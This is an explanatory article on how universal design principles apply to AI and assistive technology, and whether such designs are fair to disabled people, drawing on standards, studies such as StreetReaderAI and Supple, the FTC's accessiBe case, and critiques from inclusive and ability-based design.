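# Universal Design in AI and Assistive Technology, and Whether It Makes Them Fair to Disabled People

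## What do universal design and fairness mean?

Universal design is the practice of designing products and environments so that all people can use them, to the greatest extent possible, without adaptation or specialised design. The American architect Ronald Mace coined the term with buildings in mind. A level entrance, for example, suits wheelchair users as well as people pushing prams or carrying heavy boxes, and nobody has to add a ramp later. Designers have since applied the approach to websites, phones and software, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI), such as systems that turn speech into text, describe photographs, answer questions or rank job applicants. Some of these systems help disabled people and others assess them, so a disabled person might want to be treated fairly by a system as well as be able to use it. Fairness therefore needs separate definitions.

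### From barrier-free buildings to seven principles

Universal design grew out of barrier-free design. In the 1950s disabled veterans and their advocates in the United States demanded schooling and jobs instead of institutional care, but inaccessible buildings stood in their way. The American Standards Association published the first accessibility standard in 1961. It had no legal force until a state or local legislature adopted it, but 49 states had accessibility laws by 1973, according to *A Brief History of Universal Design*, by the Center for Universal Design, the research centre that Mace founded at North Carolina State University. Architects who applied the standards found that separate accessible features were "special," more expensive, and usually ugly, and that many of the changes helped everybody. A feature that goes into every building costs less, needs no label and may attract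 buyers. Universal design developed from that reasoning in the mid-1980s as an alternative to the barrier-free approach, according to Hamraie's *What Can Universal Design Know?* (2013).

Mace had used a wheelchair since catching polio as a child. In *Accessible Environments*, an early statement of the approach, Mace, Hardie and Place (1990) listed changes that add no cost and are barely noticeable, such as wider doors, flat thresholds, lower light switches and higher electrical sockets. Wide doors and flat thresholds help people who have trouble walking, as well as the millions who struggle to get furniture into a new home each year. Where one fixed design would not work, they proposed adaptable parts, such as a kitchen counter with adjustable height or a cabinet that can be removed to make room for a seated person's knees. They also recognized that disabled people's needs can conflict. A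 drinking fountain that juts from the wall is easy to use from a wheelchair, but a blind person's cane can pass underneath without touching it. The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" leaves room for such cases.

In his last public speech, in 1998, Mace distinguished universal design from barrier-free design and assistive technology. A blog post, *What is Universal Design?* (2003), reproduces part of the speech. Mace said that barrier-free design concentrates on disabled people and works through building codes and regulations. Universal design is "a consumer market driven issue" and concerns everyone, on the assumption that everybody has a disability or will acquire one with age. Assistive technology is for personal use and helps one individual to function with a disability. Mace's example was a pair of glasses.

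By then Mace and nine colleagues had turned the approach into a checklist. Connell, Jones and colleagues (1997), in *The Principles of Universal Design*, set out seven principles, which they meant both for evaluating existing designs and for guiding new ones:

1. Equitable use: people with diverse abilities find the design useful, and would buy it.
2. Flexibility in use: the design suits a wide range of preferences and abilities, for instance by offering a choice of methods and adapting to the user's pace.
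3. Simple and intuitive use: people can understand the design whatever their experience, knowledge, language skills or concentration at the time.
4. Perceptible information: the necessary information reaches the user whatever the surroundings and whatever the user's senses, for instance in pictures, words and touch at once.
5. Tolerance for error: accidental or unintended actions do as little damage as possible.
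6. Low physical effort: people can use the design comfortably and without tiring.
7. Size and space for approach and use: there is room to reach and operate the thing, whatever the user's body size, posture or mobility.

Most of what the principles have to offer on fairness lies in the four guidelines under equitable use:

- "Provide the same means of use for all users". The means should be "identical whenever possible; equivalent when not".
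- "Avoid segregating or stigmatizing any users." A wheelchair entrance round the back, past the bins, gets people into the building and still breaks this guideline.
- "Provisions for privacy, security, and safety should be equally available to all users." A cash machine that reads a blind customer's balance aloud to the queue is usable and fails here.
- "Make the design appealing to all users." A device that its owner is embarrassed to take out in public falls short even if it works.

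Together these require much more than access, because they concern the terms on which disabled people can use something, compared with everyone else. The principle's headline is weaker than its guidelines, since a design may be "useful and marketable to people with diverse abilities" while leaving some of them worse off. UNC Charlotte's *Principles of Universal Design* has a different headline, under which a design must not "disadvantage or stigmatize any group of users", which is much closer to a rule against discrimination.

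Connell and colleagues wrote in a closing note that their principles "address only universally usable design", and that designers must also weigh economic, engineering, cultural, gender and environmental concerns. The 2003 blogger found another gap, which is that the user appears in the principles as someone to measure and sell to, and has no part in the designing. Later writers have tried to broaden the idea. WBDG's *Universal Design*, a guide for the building trade, describes a shift of emphasis from usability towards social inclusion. People who call an AI system "universally designed" may therefore mean that anyone can operate it, or they may mean something more ambitious, such as that it promotes social inclusion.

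### Designing for everyone and adjusting for one person

Universal design entered international law through the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2006. The United Nations' *Final report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2006) keeps Mace's definition almost unchanged but widens its scope. Article 2 defines universal design as "the design of products, environments, programmes and services" that everyone can use, to the greatest extent possible, without adaptation or specialised design. The addition of services matters for AI because much of it reaches people as a service rather than as a product they own.

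The second sentence of Article 2 adds that universal design "shall not exclude assistive devices" that particular groups of disabled people need. A bank therefore cannot justify blocking screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud to blind users, on the grounds that its website is well designed. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the committee of experts that oversees the Convention, confirmed in *General comment No. 2 (2014)* that applying universal design "does not automatically eliminate the need for technical aids".

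The Convention also provides for "reasonable accommodation" (UK law uses "reasonable adjustment"), a change that removes a disadvantage for a particular disabled person. The Committee distinguished this from accessibility, the general standard that universal design serves. Accessibility concerns groups, so the duty to provide it exists before any individual asks, and an organisation cannot avoid that duty because providing access is a burden. The duty to accommodate begins when an individual needs a change in a given situation, and it applies only if the burden on the organisation is not undue.

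An exam board that drops a needless time limit for every candidate is practising universal design. If it keeps the limit and gives one dyslexic candidate an extra half hour, it is making an accommodation. The candidate has to ask for the extra time and will usually have to disclose the dyslexia to get it. Removing the limit in advance makes both steps unnecessary. But planners work from the disabilities they know about, and the Committee gave two cases where standards fall short: people with rare impairments that the standard-setters never considered, and people who do not use the method on offer, such as a blind person who does not read Braille. These people still need accommodations, however good the general design is.

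### Where disability comes from

These arrangements reflect a disagreement about what disability is. On the medical model, disability is a property of a person's body or mind, and the natural response is to treat it or compensate for it. On the social model, people have impairments, but their surroundings disable them, for example through stairs, print without an audio version, or employers' assumptions. Mace, Hardie and Place relied on something like the social model when they distinguished "physical disability" from "environmental handicap". The Convention keeps both elements. Its preamble describes disability as arising when people with impairments meet barriers in their surroundings or in other people's attitudes.

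The medical and social models of disability lead to different explanations when a machine fails. Suppose a voice assistant cannot follow a man who stutters. On the medical model, the problem is his stutter, and the remedy is speech therapy or a different device. On the social model, the developers are at fault because they trained the assistant on fluent speech. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) adopted the social model because, on that view, an AI system can reduce disability or add to it, depending on its design. *Cripping AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that researchers study how AI practices themselves construct some people as "disabled", instead of taking the category as given.

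Neither model is enough on its own. A person in constant pain would still be in pain in a perfectly designed city. But the social model is useful for judging technology because it focuses on what engineers can change.

### Fairness between groups and between individuals

Researchers in computer science, law and the social sciences have produced many formal measures of fairness, and *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) names several. Most measures belong to one of two families.

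Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as an error rate, to be equal across groups. A speech recogniser is fair in this sense to people who stutter if it gets the same percentage of words wrong for them as for everyone else. Whether a system counts as fair can depend on which statistic one chooses and how one defines the groups.

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects receive similar outcomes. For example, two applicants may give equally good answers in an online test, but one uses a screen reader and takes twice as long. They should get similar scores if speed is irrelevant to the job, though for a job like air traffic control, the employer may have an argument for counting speed. Deciding which respects are relevant is hard, and no formula can do it.

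A system can be fair between groups and still be unfair between individuals. For example, hiring software might shortlist the same share of disabled and non-disabled applicants, but pick almost at random among the disabled ones because it processes their data poorly. Two equally able blind applicants could then get opposite results.

Unfairness can also be classified by the harm it does. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) describes the two usual kinds. Allocative harm is the unfair loss of a good or opportunity, such as a job, loan or benefit. Representational harm comes from demeaning, stereotyping or omitting a group. Guo and colleagues give a disability example of each. Software might misread an autistic applicant's emotional state or personality and pass the error to an automatic hiring system, and the applicant would miss out on a job. A search engine might return stereotyped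 pictures of disabled people, or hardly any, and so confirm what its users already believed.

Most of the examples that Guo and colleagues collected fit neither heading well. A smart speaker that cannot understand its owner works worse for some people than for others, which they class as a harm to quality of service, but it doesn't deny anyone a job or insult anyone. They cited measured failures for some technologies, but many of their cases were hypotheses from 2019 that they wanted others to test. The evidence has grown since then. *Cripping AI* cites several studies that found AI models both less accurate and biased on tasks related to disability.

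### Three kinds of system, four things to judge

Disabled people encounter AI in three ways. One is through tools designed as assistive technology. Microsoft's Seeing AI and Google's Lookout recognise objects and read text for people who cannot see them, and word prediction helps people who cannot speak compose messages faster on speech-generating devices. Users often cannot check the output of such tools. A profoundly deaf person, for example, has to trust that captions match what was said.

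Disabled people also use general-purpose AI, such as search engines, chatbots and voice assistants. The main danger with these products is exclusion. For example, people who do not speak cannot use a product that accepts only spoken commands.

Other systems make decisions about people, or produce scores that someone else uses to decide. They filter job applications, grade essays and flag suspected fraud. A disabled person assessed by such a system is seldom its customer and may not know it exists. Guo and colleagues point to systems that use the time someone takes on a task to help determine whether the input is legitimate. These systems can misclassify a person who uses a screen reader or a single switch as a spammer or a bot.

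These kinds overlap. The Center for Universal Design described a "gray zone" between universal and assistive products and gave examples of products that moved in each direction. Oxo introduced its thick-handled Good Grips kitchen tools in 1990 for people with arthritis, and they became a mainstream success. Voice recognition moved the other way, from a high-tech product for small markets into rehabilitation. Today the same speech model can caption a lecture for a deaf student, take dictation from an office worker and transcribe a job interview for scoring. An error that is a nuisance in the dictation could keep the interviewee from getting the job.

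That interview shows why a single verdict of "fair" or "unfair" is too coarse. Suppose a company asks applicants to record answers on video, and software transcribes and scores them. Four things can be fair or unfair: the interface, the model's accuracy, the decision, and the applicant's power to refuse or contest the process. A blind applicant may be unable to find the record button with a screen reader. The transcript may be nearly perfect for most applicants but full of mistakes for one who stutters. Even with a flawless transcript, the decision can be unfair if the scoring rewards eye contact or quick replies that the job does not require. The power to refuse or contest includes being able to ask for a human interviewer without losing one's place, learn why one failed, and have someone with authority look again. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Summary of standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025)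 lists part of that power as a goal of its AI standard: disabled people should have choices, "including the choice not to use AI".

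## How are universal design principles applied to AI systems?

Designers apply the seven principles to AI mainly by offering several forms of input and output, making errors easy to undo, simplifying language, and adapting the interface to each user. In *Disability data futures*, by Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024), the engineer Rupa Valdez writes that universal design, "with its focus on use", is a good guide to making AI interfaces accessible. Valdez would extend it to explanations of how an AI system works, which would use plain language, pictures and several media.

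### Several forms of input and output

People can use the same AI model through many kinds of input and output. Speech recognition turns a spoken question into text, the model writes an answer, and the user's device reads it aloud, shows it on screen or sends it to a Braille display. Someone who can neither speak nor type can use a switch, often one large button, to pick letters or commands as the software highlights them in turn.

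*StreetReaderAI* (2025) describes a prototype that lets blind people explore the street-level photographs in Google Street View. Users move with the arrow keys and ask about the scene by typing or speaking. The program answers in its own voice or through the user's screen reader. When eleven blind people tried it, they spoke over 94% of their questions, perhaps partly because the keyboard was unfamiliar.

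People with related disabilities may use the same tool differently. *GamerAstra* (2025) presents a tool that describes video games to blind and low-vision players. Low-vision players tended to explore the screen with the mouse, while blind players, who could not tell where the pointer was, relied on the keyboard.

Changing the form of the output can also mean changing its timing. Google's *Explore feature themes*, a guide for developers, recommends that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for the user) pause a video to insert a spoken description of what is on screen. Otherwise the description would play over the soundtrack, and a blind viewer would miss part of both.

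### Undoing errors and simplifying language

StreetReaderAI has keys for returning to the previous location, repeating the last message and stopping the speech. The researchers put tactile markers on the important keys, but five of the eleven participants still accidentally pressed a key that closed the program. Asking for confirmation before closing would have been a simple way to apply the fifth principle, tolerance for error.

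An AI agent can also make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button. Owusu Ansah, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Insight*, describe an Android assistant for blind users that limits this risk. The software sends the model a structured description of the screen, and the model must reply in a fixed format, choosing from a list of permitted actions such as clicking, scrolling or entering text. These limits should stop it from trying to press a button that isn't there, but it could still choose "Pay now" when the user wanted "Save for later", so a careful designer would add a confirmation step.

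Users can undo an error only if they notice it. StreetReaderAI answered 703 of 816 questions correctly (86.3%) and 32 wrongly, and most of the others got a partly correct answer or none. Twenty of the wrong answers were false denials that an object, such as a bench or a bike rack, was there. Nothing in such an answer would alert a blind user to the mistake. Participants asked for clarification or confirmation in 59 of their 917 chat messages, but they were asking the same model that had made the mistake.

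Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can also simplify documents. *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (2026) points to work on turning complex documents into Easy-to-Read formats, which use short sentences and common words. This can help people with intellectual disabilities, as well as most other people who read official documents such as tax letters. However, the model may remove a condition along with the jargon. If a simplified benefits letter leaves out the deadline for an appeal, the reader could miss it and lose the benefit, so the full text should remain easily available.

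### Matching an interface to declared needs

The most direct way to adapt an interface is to ask people what they need. AccessForAll is a standard for recording the answers so that software can act on them. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish it as ISO/IEC 24751. They wrote it for online education, but the method would suit other digital services. ISO/IEC (2008) set out the user's side of the match in Part 2, which ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed as current in 2026. The process runs roughly as follows:

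1. The user answers questions in a form, and software turns the answers into a profile. The profile covers display (how information appears), control (how the person operates the device) and content (extra or alternative material, such as captions).
2. The user rates each item as "required", "preferred", "optionally use" or "prohibited". Someone with photosensitive epilepsy can prohibit flashing images. Someone with a sore wrist can prefer a keyboard but accept a mouse when there is no alternative.
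3. The publisher describes the material in matching terms, for which ISO/IEC provided a common language in Part 3.
4. Software compares the two descriptions. It then delivers the material as it is, changes its presentation or substitutes an alternative.

When a blind student requires Braille output and a history course includes a scanned map with no text description, the software can detect the mismatch and look for a described version. If none exists, a generative model could now write a description on demand, though the description might be wrong.

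The profile records what a person can use rather than a diagnosis. According to the standard, knowing that a user is blind is not enough to determine whether they read Braille. In line with the social model, the standard defines disability in this setting as a mismatch between a user's needs and the material delivered. ISO/IEC (2025) kept this approach in ISO/IEC 4932, a newer set of core terms for AccessForAll. In these terms, "non-visual" does not imply blindness, because the user may be driving and watching the road.

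Under the 2008 standard, people should be able to keep several profiles, such as one for school and one for home, and to change, move or delete them. This gives them a good deal of control over what they disclose, but a profile that requires Braille output still reveals a lot about its owner.

### Generating a layout from measured ability

Many people never adjust settings that they could change. This was one reason for Supple, a University of Washington system that generates a whole interface for one person. *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2010) treated layout as an optimisation problem.

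A programmer first specifies what the interface has to do, without saying how it should look. A control panel for a classroom might need a brightness level from 0 to 10 and an on/off setting for the projector. Formally, the specification is a pair, I = ⟨S, C⟩, where S is a tree of these functions and C is a set of constraints, such as requiring all the lights to have identical controls. Each function can take several forms, so the brightness control could be a slider, a list or a row of buttons.

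Supple then gives each possible layout a cost, which is a number that rises as the layout becomes less suitable for this person and device. It looks for

the layout R with the lowest cost(R), among all layouts that satisfy C and fit the device.

There may be as many as 10¹⁷ possible layouts. The search method, branch and bound, discards whole families of layouts once it calculates that none of them will beat the best one found so far. For one class of cost functions, it found the exact optimum in under a second in most cases.

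The program can rate designs using a person's stated preferences or measurements of how well they control a pointer. If someone's hand shakes, small targets rate worse, and the program may choose larger buttons even if it has to spread them over more screens. *Automatically generating user interfaces*, by Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld, reports a preliminary study of Supple++, a version that measures a person's movement in a one-time test. One user completed tasks that had been impossible for her with a standard interface. The others saved an average of 20% of their time, with results ranging from a 3% slowdown to a 43% speed-up. The larger 2010 paper found that people with different motor abilities benefited from very different designs. It presented Supple as an alternative for people poorly served by hand-made interfaces, not as a replacement for designers.

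### Language models that adapt the interface

A language model can produce an interface from a description in ordinary words, without a formal specification or a cost function. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) suggests giving the model a user's ability profile as a constraint. This would make Supple's idea much easier to apply, but it would lose Supple's guarantee. Supple returned the layout that minimized its cost function while meeting the constraints, whereas a language model may violate a constraint and still produce something that looks finished. The paper cites an evaluation which found that language models frequently produced inaccessible code for Android interfaces.

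Google applies universal design to AI through "natively adaptive interfaces". Croak and Sepah (2026), in *How AI tools can redefine universal design to increase accessibility*, want to close the "accessibility gap", the delay between a feature's release and the arrival of an assistive layer for it. In their prototype for reading web pages, a central agent, the "Orchestrator", keeps track of the document and passes tasks to specialised agents. One summarises, and another changes settings such as text size. Users say what they want instead of searching through menus. Google's *Natively Adaptive Interfaces* contrasts this approach with "bolted-on" accessibility features.

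Croak and Sepah describe their prototypes as "proven" but report no figures from user studies. One prototype they cite, StreetReaderAI, has a published study. Its model can use an optional profile in which users describe their vision, mobility and travel habits. Without a profile, it assumes that the user is blind and may use a white cane or a guide dog. Eleven participants each tested the tool in one laboratory session of up to two hours, first investigating places such as a bus stop and a playground, then exploring walking routes. They rated its usefulness at 6.4 out of 7 on average, and all of them wanted it as a product, but they sometimes became disoriented and had trouble telling which answers were true.

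None of the participants had used a street-view tool before, so their enthusiasm partly reflects getting any access to something sighted people have had for years. That access is valuable, but one supervised session cannot show how people would cope with the errors on an actual journey. The evaluation of *ViDscribe* (2026), a tool for customising AI descriptions of online videos, was closer to ordinary use. Eight blind people used it for at least ten minutes a day over five days, and chose the videos, times and places themselves.

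Researchers have not settled whether a system should rely on what people tell it. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of generated interfaces. Their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Twelve new users then preferred interfaces based on a few of their own comparisons over interfaces based on their written preferences. The study did not focus on disabled people, but its result suggests that a written profile can miss what someone wants. *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards* (2026) proposes learning from users' behaviour instead of relying on explicit profiles, as most accessibility tools of this kind do. A system that learns from behaviour may guess at a disability that the user never mentioned.

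### A clinic's booking agent

A clinic that replaces its telephone menu with an AI voice agent could apply all seven principles. The agent asks for the caller's name, date of birth, reason for the visit and preferred day, and then offers an appointment.

| Principle | What the clinic changes | A patient who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable use | Phone, text message, web page and receptionist all offer the same appointments, and nobody has to give a diagnosis to switch between them. | A deaf patient who books by text |
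| Flexibility in use | Callers can speak or press keys, and the agent waits longer before treating silence as the end of an answer. | A man who stutters and pauses in the middle of a word |
| Simple and intuitive use | The agent asks one short question at a time: "Which day suits you?" | A patient with an intellectual disability |
| Perceptible information | The agent repeats details on request and sends them in a text message that a screen reader can read. | A caller who is hard of hearing |
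| Tolerance for error | The agent reads back each answer, and the caller presses 1 to accept it or 2 to correct it. | Anyone whose "Tuesday" came out as "Thursday" |
| Low physical effort | The call works hands-free, and callers who find the keys tiring can confirm by voice. | A patient with muscle weakness |
| Size and space for approach and use | The web page has large, widely spaced buttons that also work with a switch. | A patient with a tremor |

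The last principle has to be interpreted somewhat loosely to apply to AI systems, since it was written with reach and body size in mind. The others apply easily, and a reviewer might well approve the result.

Suppose a woman whose speech is slurred after a stroke calls, and the speech recogniser gets 95% of most callers' answers right but only 60% of hers. (These figures are invented, and real error rates depend on the recogniser and the speaker.) If errors on the four answers are independent, most callers have an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of getting through without a correction, while she has a 13% chance (0.6⁴).

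Reading the answers back prevents a wrong booking, but it does not make the recogniser more accurate. She will need about 6.7 attempts on average to give four answers, compared with 4.2 for other callers. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each repetition is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A recogniser that has misheard an unusual surname once may well mishear it every time.

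If a clinic's voice booking agent misunderstands a caller with slurred speech, a good interface makes it easy for her to switch to text or ask for the receptionist. These alternatives may not be equivalent, though. If the agent works all night and the receptionist leaves at five, a caller who needs the receptionist has fewer hours in which to book. The clinic could meet the seven principles at the interface without discovering how often its agent fails these callers, because the principles don't require it to measure recognition errors separately for people with slurred speech. To measure and reduce these errors, the clinic would need recordings from such callers, made with their consent, and a recogniser that it could replace or retrain.

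### Built in or added afterwards

Clinics and shops with inaccessible websites can also buy a quick fix called an accessibility overlay, which is software that changes how a web page looks or behaves during a visit without permanently changing the underlying code. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Misleading Artificial Intelligence Claims by Marketer of Website Accessibility Widget* (2025) lists colour contrast, text size, animation and navigation among the things an overlay can alter.

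Some barriers are in the page's code. Large, bold text may look like a heading, but a screen reader needs a label in the code to identify it as one. If the label is missing, the overlay has to infer the page's structure and may get it wrong. A developer can avoid this problem by adding the label when building the page.

The company accessiBe sold an AI-powered overlay called accessWidget. The company advertised compliance with disability law and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main technical standard for web accessibility, "in 48 hours for only $490 per year", according to the official complaint as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, announced a complaint that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC alleged that accessWidget had in some cases failed to make basic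 components such as menus, headings, tables and images accessible, and that accessiBe had passed off paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

The FTC finalized its settlement order in April 2025. The order required the company to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant. The case undermines the idea that a business can leave its website as it is and buy accessibility separately, but because it concerned advertising, it did not make overlays illegal or establish that they never help.

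Building accessibility in from the start cannot solve every problem either. Ryskeldiev (2026), in *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge*, studied online marketplaces where individuals sell to each other. A platform can follow WCAG and still be full of blurry photographs and descriptions that omit an item's colour or condition, because sellers upload them after the designers have finished. Ryskeldiev proposes using AI to reshape the page at the moment of use. Three prototypes, including a browser extension that rewrites pages and a chatbot that helps with listings, measurably improved on existing assistive tools. Like overlays, they make repairs after the platform is built, but this is easier to justify for content that sellers add later than for a menu the company wrote itself.

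AI also affects what developers build. *Accessibility in the age of AI* (Gorla, 2026) cites an annual survey of a million home pages that found notable increases in accessibility errors in 2026, after several years of gradual improvement. Gorla thinks AI-written code has probably contributed, since models learn from existing websites, many of which are inaccessible. The timing of the increase fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

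### How often disabled people take part

In health research, the designers of AI systems seldom involve disabled people. *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications* (Kaboré, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 studies on AI and disability published between 2015 and 2025. About 60% of the studies mentioned equity, but only 12 (12.9%) took concrete steps towards it, such as adapting a tool for a vulnerable group, and only six (6.5%) used participatory approaches.

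The review covered only health research and excluded conference papers, where much of the work on interfaces appears. Kaboré and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated participation for this reason. But they also defined participation broadly, counting usability testing, in which people try something others have already designed, as well as co-design, in which they help decide what it should be. One of the six studies qualified by including communication and literacy skills in a method for diagnosing language disorders in preschool children, which does not seem to give disabled people a say.

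Co-design can change what a system is for. Georgia Tech (2026) described sessions in which five blind or low-vision students and two teachers helped plan an AI assistant for EarSketch, a platform that teaches programming through music. The students wanted an assistant that knew what they were working on, helped them find their way around and explained errors without doing the work for them. "You won't learn anything," one of them said of an AI that wrote the whole song. Without the students, a developer might have assumed that the best assistant would produce working code as quickly as possible.

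Valdez recommends combining universal design with methods that involve users at every stage, and with community-based research, in which disabled people also help choose which problems AI should address. At the clinic, for example, patients might have wanted shorter waiting lists more than a talking computer.

### Is general-purpose AI a step towards universal design?

An ordinary chatbot can now read a letter aloud, describe a photograph, shorten a report and take dictation. Disabled people once needed separate, often expensive products for these jobs. Now they can use the same product as everyone else, which avoids the stigma of special equipment and gives companies a commercial reason to maintain it. Google's *Natively Adaptive Interfaces (NAI) accessibility benefits* adds the familiar argument that features made for disabled people help everybody, quoting the designer Rama Gheerawo: "If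 you design for the edges, you get the center for free." This wider benefit is known as the curb-cut effect, after the ramps cut into pavements.

There is a strong case that AI meets the universal design principles of flexibility and perceptible information. It may also be affordable. *GamerAstra* estimates that someone who plays for 30 hours a week would spend about $0.45 a week on the AI model. But the curb-cut argument is that designs made for disabled people go on to benefit everyone, and most general-purpose AI has developed in the opposite direction. Companies built it for people who can type or speak fluently, and the benefits for disabled people followed.

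That origin still matters for people who find it hard to produce language. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) makes this point about people with speech or motor impairments, such as those caused by ALS, and explores brain signals as another way for them to give a model feedback. For someone who selects letters with a switch, even a 20-word request takes a lot of effort. Designers can reduce that effort, as *I, Robot?* (2025) illustrates with an AI speech aid that instructs the model to complete the user's thoughts in the way that person usually speaks. In that case, though, the general model has become part of an assistive product.

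StreetReaderAI similarly uses Google's general-purpose Gemini model for its descriptions. But its developers, who had worked with blind users, also had to build their own map of possible movements, because Street View's existing links between photographs left blind users stuck at some crossroads.

Equal privacy is harder to achieve. The assistant that Owusu Ansah and colleagues built reduced mental effort and task time compared with TalkBack, Android's standard screen reader, but it works by sending the contents of the screen to Gemini. A blind person who uses it to read a bank balance or a message from a doctor has to share that information with an AI company, which a sighted person doesn't have to do. A model that ran entirely on the phone would remove that difference.

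## Can one design be fair to people whose needs differ?

A single design can serve many disability groups, but rarely all equally well, so designers have to decide whom to favour. Defenders of universal design point to features that have helped nearly everyone. Critics reply that designs meant for everyone tend to serve some people better than others. Two rival approaches, inclusive design and ability-based design, try to fit the product to each person instead, but this stops working when people have to share it.

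### The argument from curb cuts

Wheelchair users need curb cuts, the ramps from pavement to road, to cross the street. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) lists others who benefit, such as parents with prams, workers wheeling heavy loads and people on scooters. It also gives a digital equivalent, browser zoom, which helps people with low vision and people sitting far from the screen.

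Such cases support Mace's commercial argument for universal design, since companies can sell a widely used feature more cheaply and without the stigma of special equipment. In *Designing Collective Access*, Aimi Hamraie (2013), a scholar of disability and design, calls this reasoning "added value" and distinguishes it from "broad accessibility", the aim of making a place usable by as many kinds of people as possible. Justifying a ramp by its use to people with prams suggests that its use to wheelchair users isn't reason enough to build it. Hamraie thinks access, like racial desegregation, is worth having for its own sake and shouldn't need to be justified by its benefit to other consumers.

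The choice of argument can affect what a city builds. Hamraie points out that a curb cut may be too steep or narrow for someone in a manual wheelchair and still suit a person pushing a pram. A city that counted everybody who used the curb cut would record a success, even if some wheelchair users couldn't use it.

Hamraie accepts that a product has to be marketable before anyone will make it. So an accessibility team may reasonably mention the wider benefit when it asks for money, but it should be wary of using that benefit to decide which features to build, because that would put rare needs at a disadvantage. For example, hardly any sighted person wants Braille output, so it would rank below captions however much a deafblind reader depends on it.

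The usual story also leaves out how some curb cuts came about. Disabled activists took sledgehammers to pavements at night. *Building Access* (Hamraie, 2017), a history of universal design, also describes activists making their own curb cuts and ramps from salvaged materials. The blogger crystaljjlee objects to telling the story as a lesson in empathy, in which non-disabled designers discover the unexpected rewards of thinking about access.

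### Who is "everyone"?

*Building Access* asks "who counts as everyone" and how designers know. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers tested early American accessibility guidelines on disabled students at the University of Illinois. Many of the students available for this research were veterans, mostly white men. When researchers studied the home, they took a white disabled housewife as their standard user. People of colour and people with mental disabilities featured far less in this work, although the guidelines were meant to open buildings to disabled people in general.

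By the 1980s, Ronald Mace and others were challenging these standard users. But none of the seven headline principles of universal design from 1997 mentions disabled people, and builders' magazines, newspapers and textbooks began presenting universal design as simply good design, with little to do with disability. Hamraie is also unconvinced by the claim that everyone is or will be disabled, which is "perplexing at best" to people who already live with exclusion.

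Neutral wording made sense because principles that singled out disabled people might have brought back the "special" label that Mace wanted to remove. But neutral wording also lets a designer meet the vague goal of designing for "everyone" by picturing the customers she already has.

Hamraie wants to reform universal design rather than abandon it. *Designing Collective Access* proposes keeping disability at the centre while looking for designs that benefit several excluded groups. For example, a single-user, gender-neutral toilet can suit both a wheelchair user who needs a carer's help and a transgender person who feels unsafe in both the men's and women's toilets.

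### Inclusive design: one size fits one

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, writes in *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One* that the one thing disabled people share is being different enough from the norm that standard products don't fit them. They vary more than people who can use standard designs, and they have less freedom to adapt to a bad fit. A design for a category such as "blind people" will therefore not suit everyone in it. (Treviranus's criticism of statistical decision-making also rests on this variation.) The centre's *What is inclusive design?* gives the hypothetical example of a blind person who doesn't read Braille but has enough sight for pictures to help with navigation.

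Inclusive design, in this sense, has three dimensions:

1. Recognise that each person is unique. The aim is a "one-size-fits-one" arrangement for each user within a single integrated system.
2. Make the process inclusive. People who cannot use the present design, or who struggle with it, help to plan the next one, and at each round the team asks "who is still missing?"
3. Remember that every design sits inside a larger, changing system. A fix for some people can create barriers for others, so designers should look for changes with a wider and longer-lasting benefit.

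Treviranus thinks computers make the first dimension practical. An architect has to settle on one front door or a few, but software can give each visitor a different entrance, even when they arrive together and are going to the same place.

Treviranus adds three conditions. The personal version must not be a separate product, because separate products cost more and soon become incompatible with everything else. If the system learns what someone needs, that person should direct what it learns and gain the insight from it. The best fit is the one that serves the goal, even if another would be more comfortable, so a student's version of a course should still be difficult enough to teach something.

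Inclusive design is closer to universal design than the slogans suggest. Universal design allows for adjustable parts and flexibility in use, and the Centre describes its own approach as universal design "with a number of distinctions". The larger difference is in who takes part. A designer working alone can apply the 1997 principles, but the second dimension of inclusive design requires other people to be involved.

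Treviranus also says the framework has no testable criteria and no ordered checklist. That suits a subject in which people vary so much, but it makes the framework hard to enforce. A wheelchair user can prove that a doorway is too narrow by measuring it, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to ask who was missing.

### Ability-based design: the system does the adapting

*Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018) begins with the abilities that designers assume a product's users have. A wall-mounted screen at the University of Washington displayed the instruction "just touch the screen". To follow it, visitors had to read and understand it, raise an arm, extend a finger, see the target, land on it, hold steady and lift off without sliding.

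Designers often base such assumptions on an average user, who may not exist. After the Second World War the US Air Force was losing pilots and planes in peacetime crashes, so its engineers measured 4,063 pilots on 140 dimensions and built cockpits to fit the average. Lieutenant Gilbert Daniels then took the ten most important dimensions, allowed a tolerance of 30% of the range around each average, and found that no pilot fell within it on all ten. Crashes declined only after the Air Force introduced adjustable cockpits that covered the 5th to the 95th percentile of pilots' measurements.

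Wobbrock and colleagues use this story to argue for adjustment, but it also shows a limitation. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile leaves out a tenth of pilots on each dimension. If ten dimensions were independent, only about 35% of pilots (0.9¹⁰) would fall inside the range on all of them. Body measurements tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, but an adjustable design still has limits that somebody has to set.

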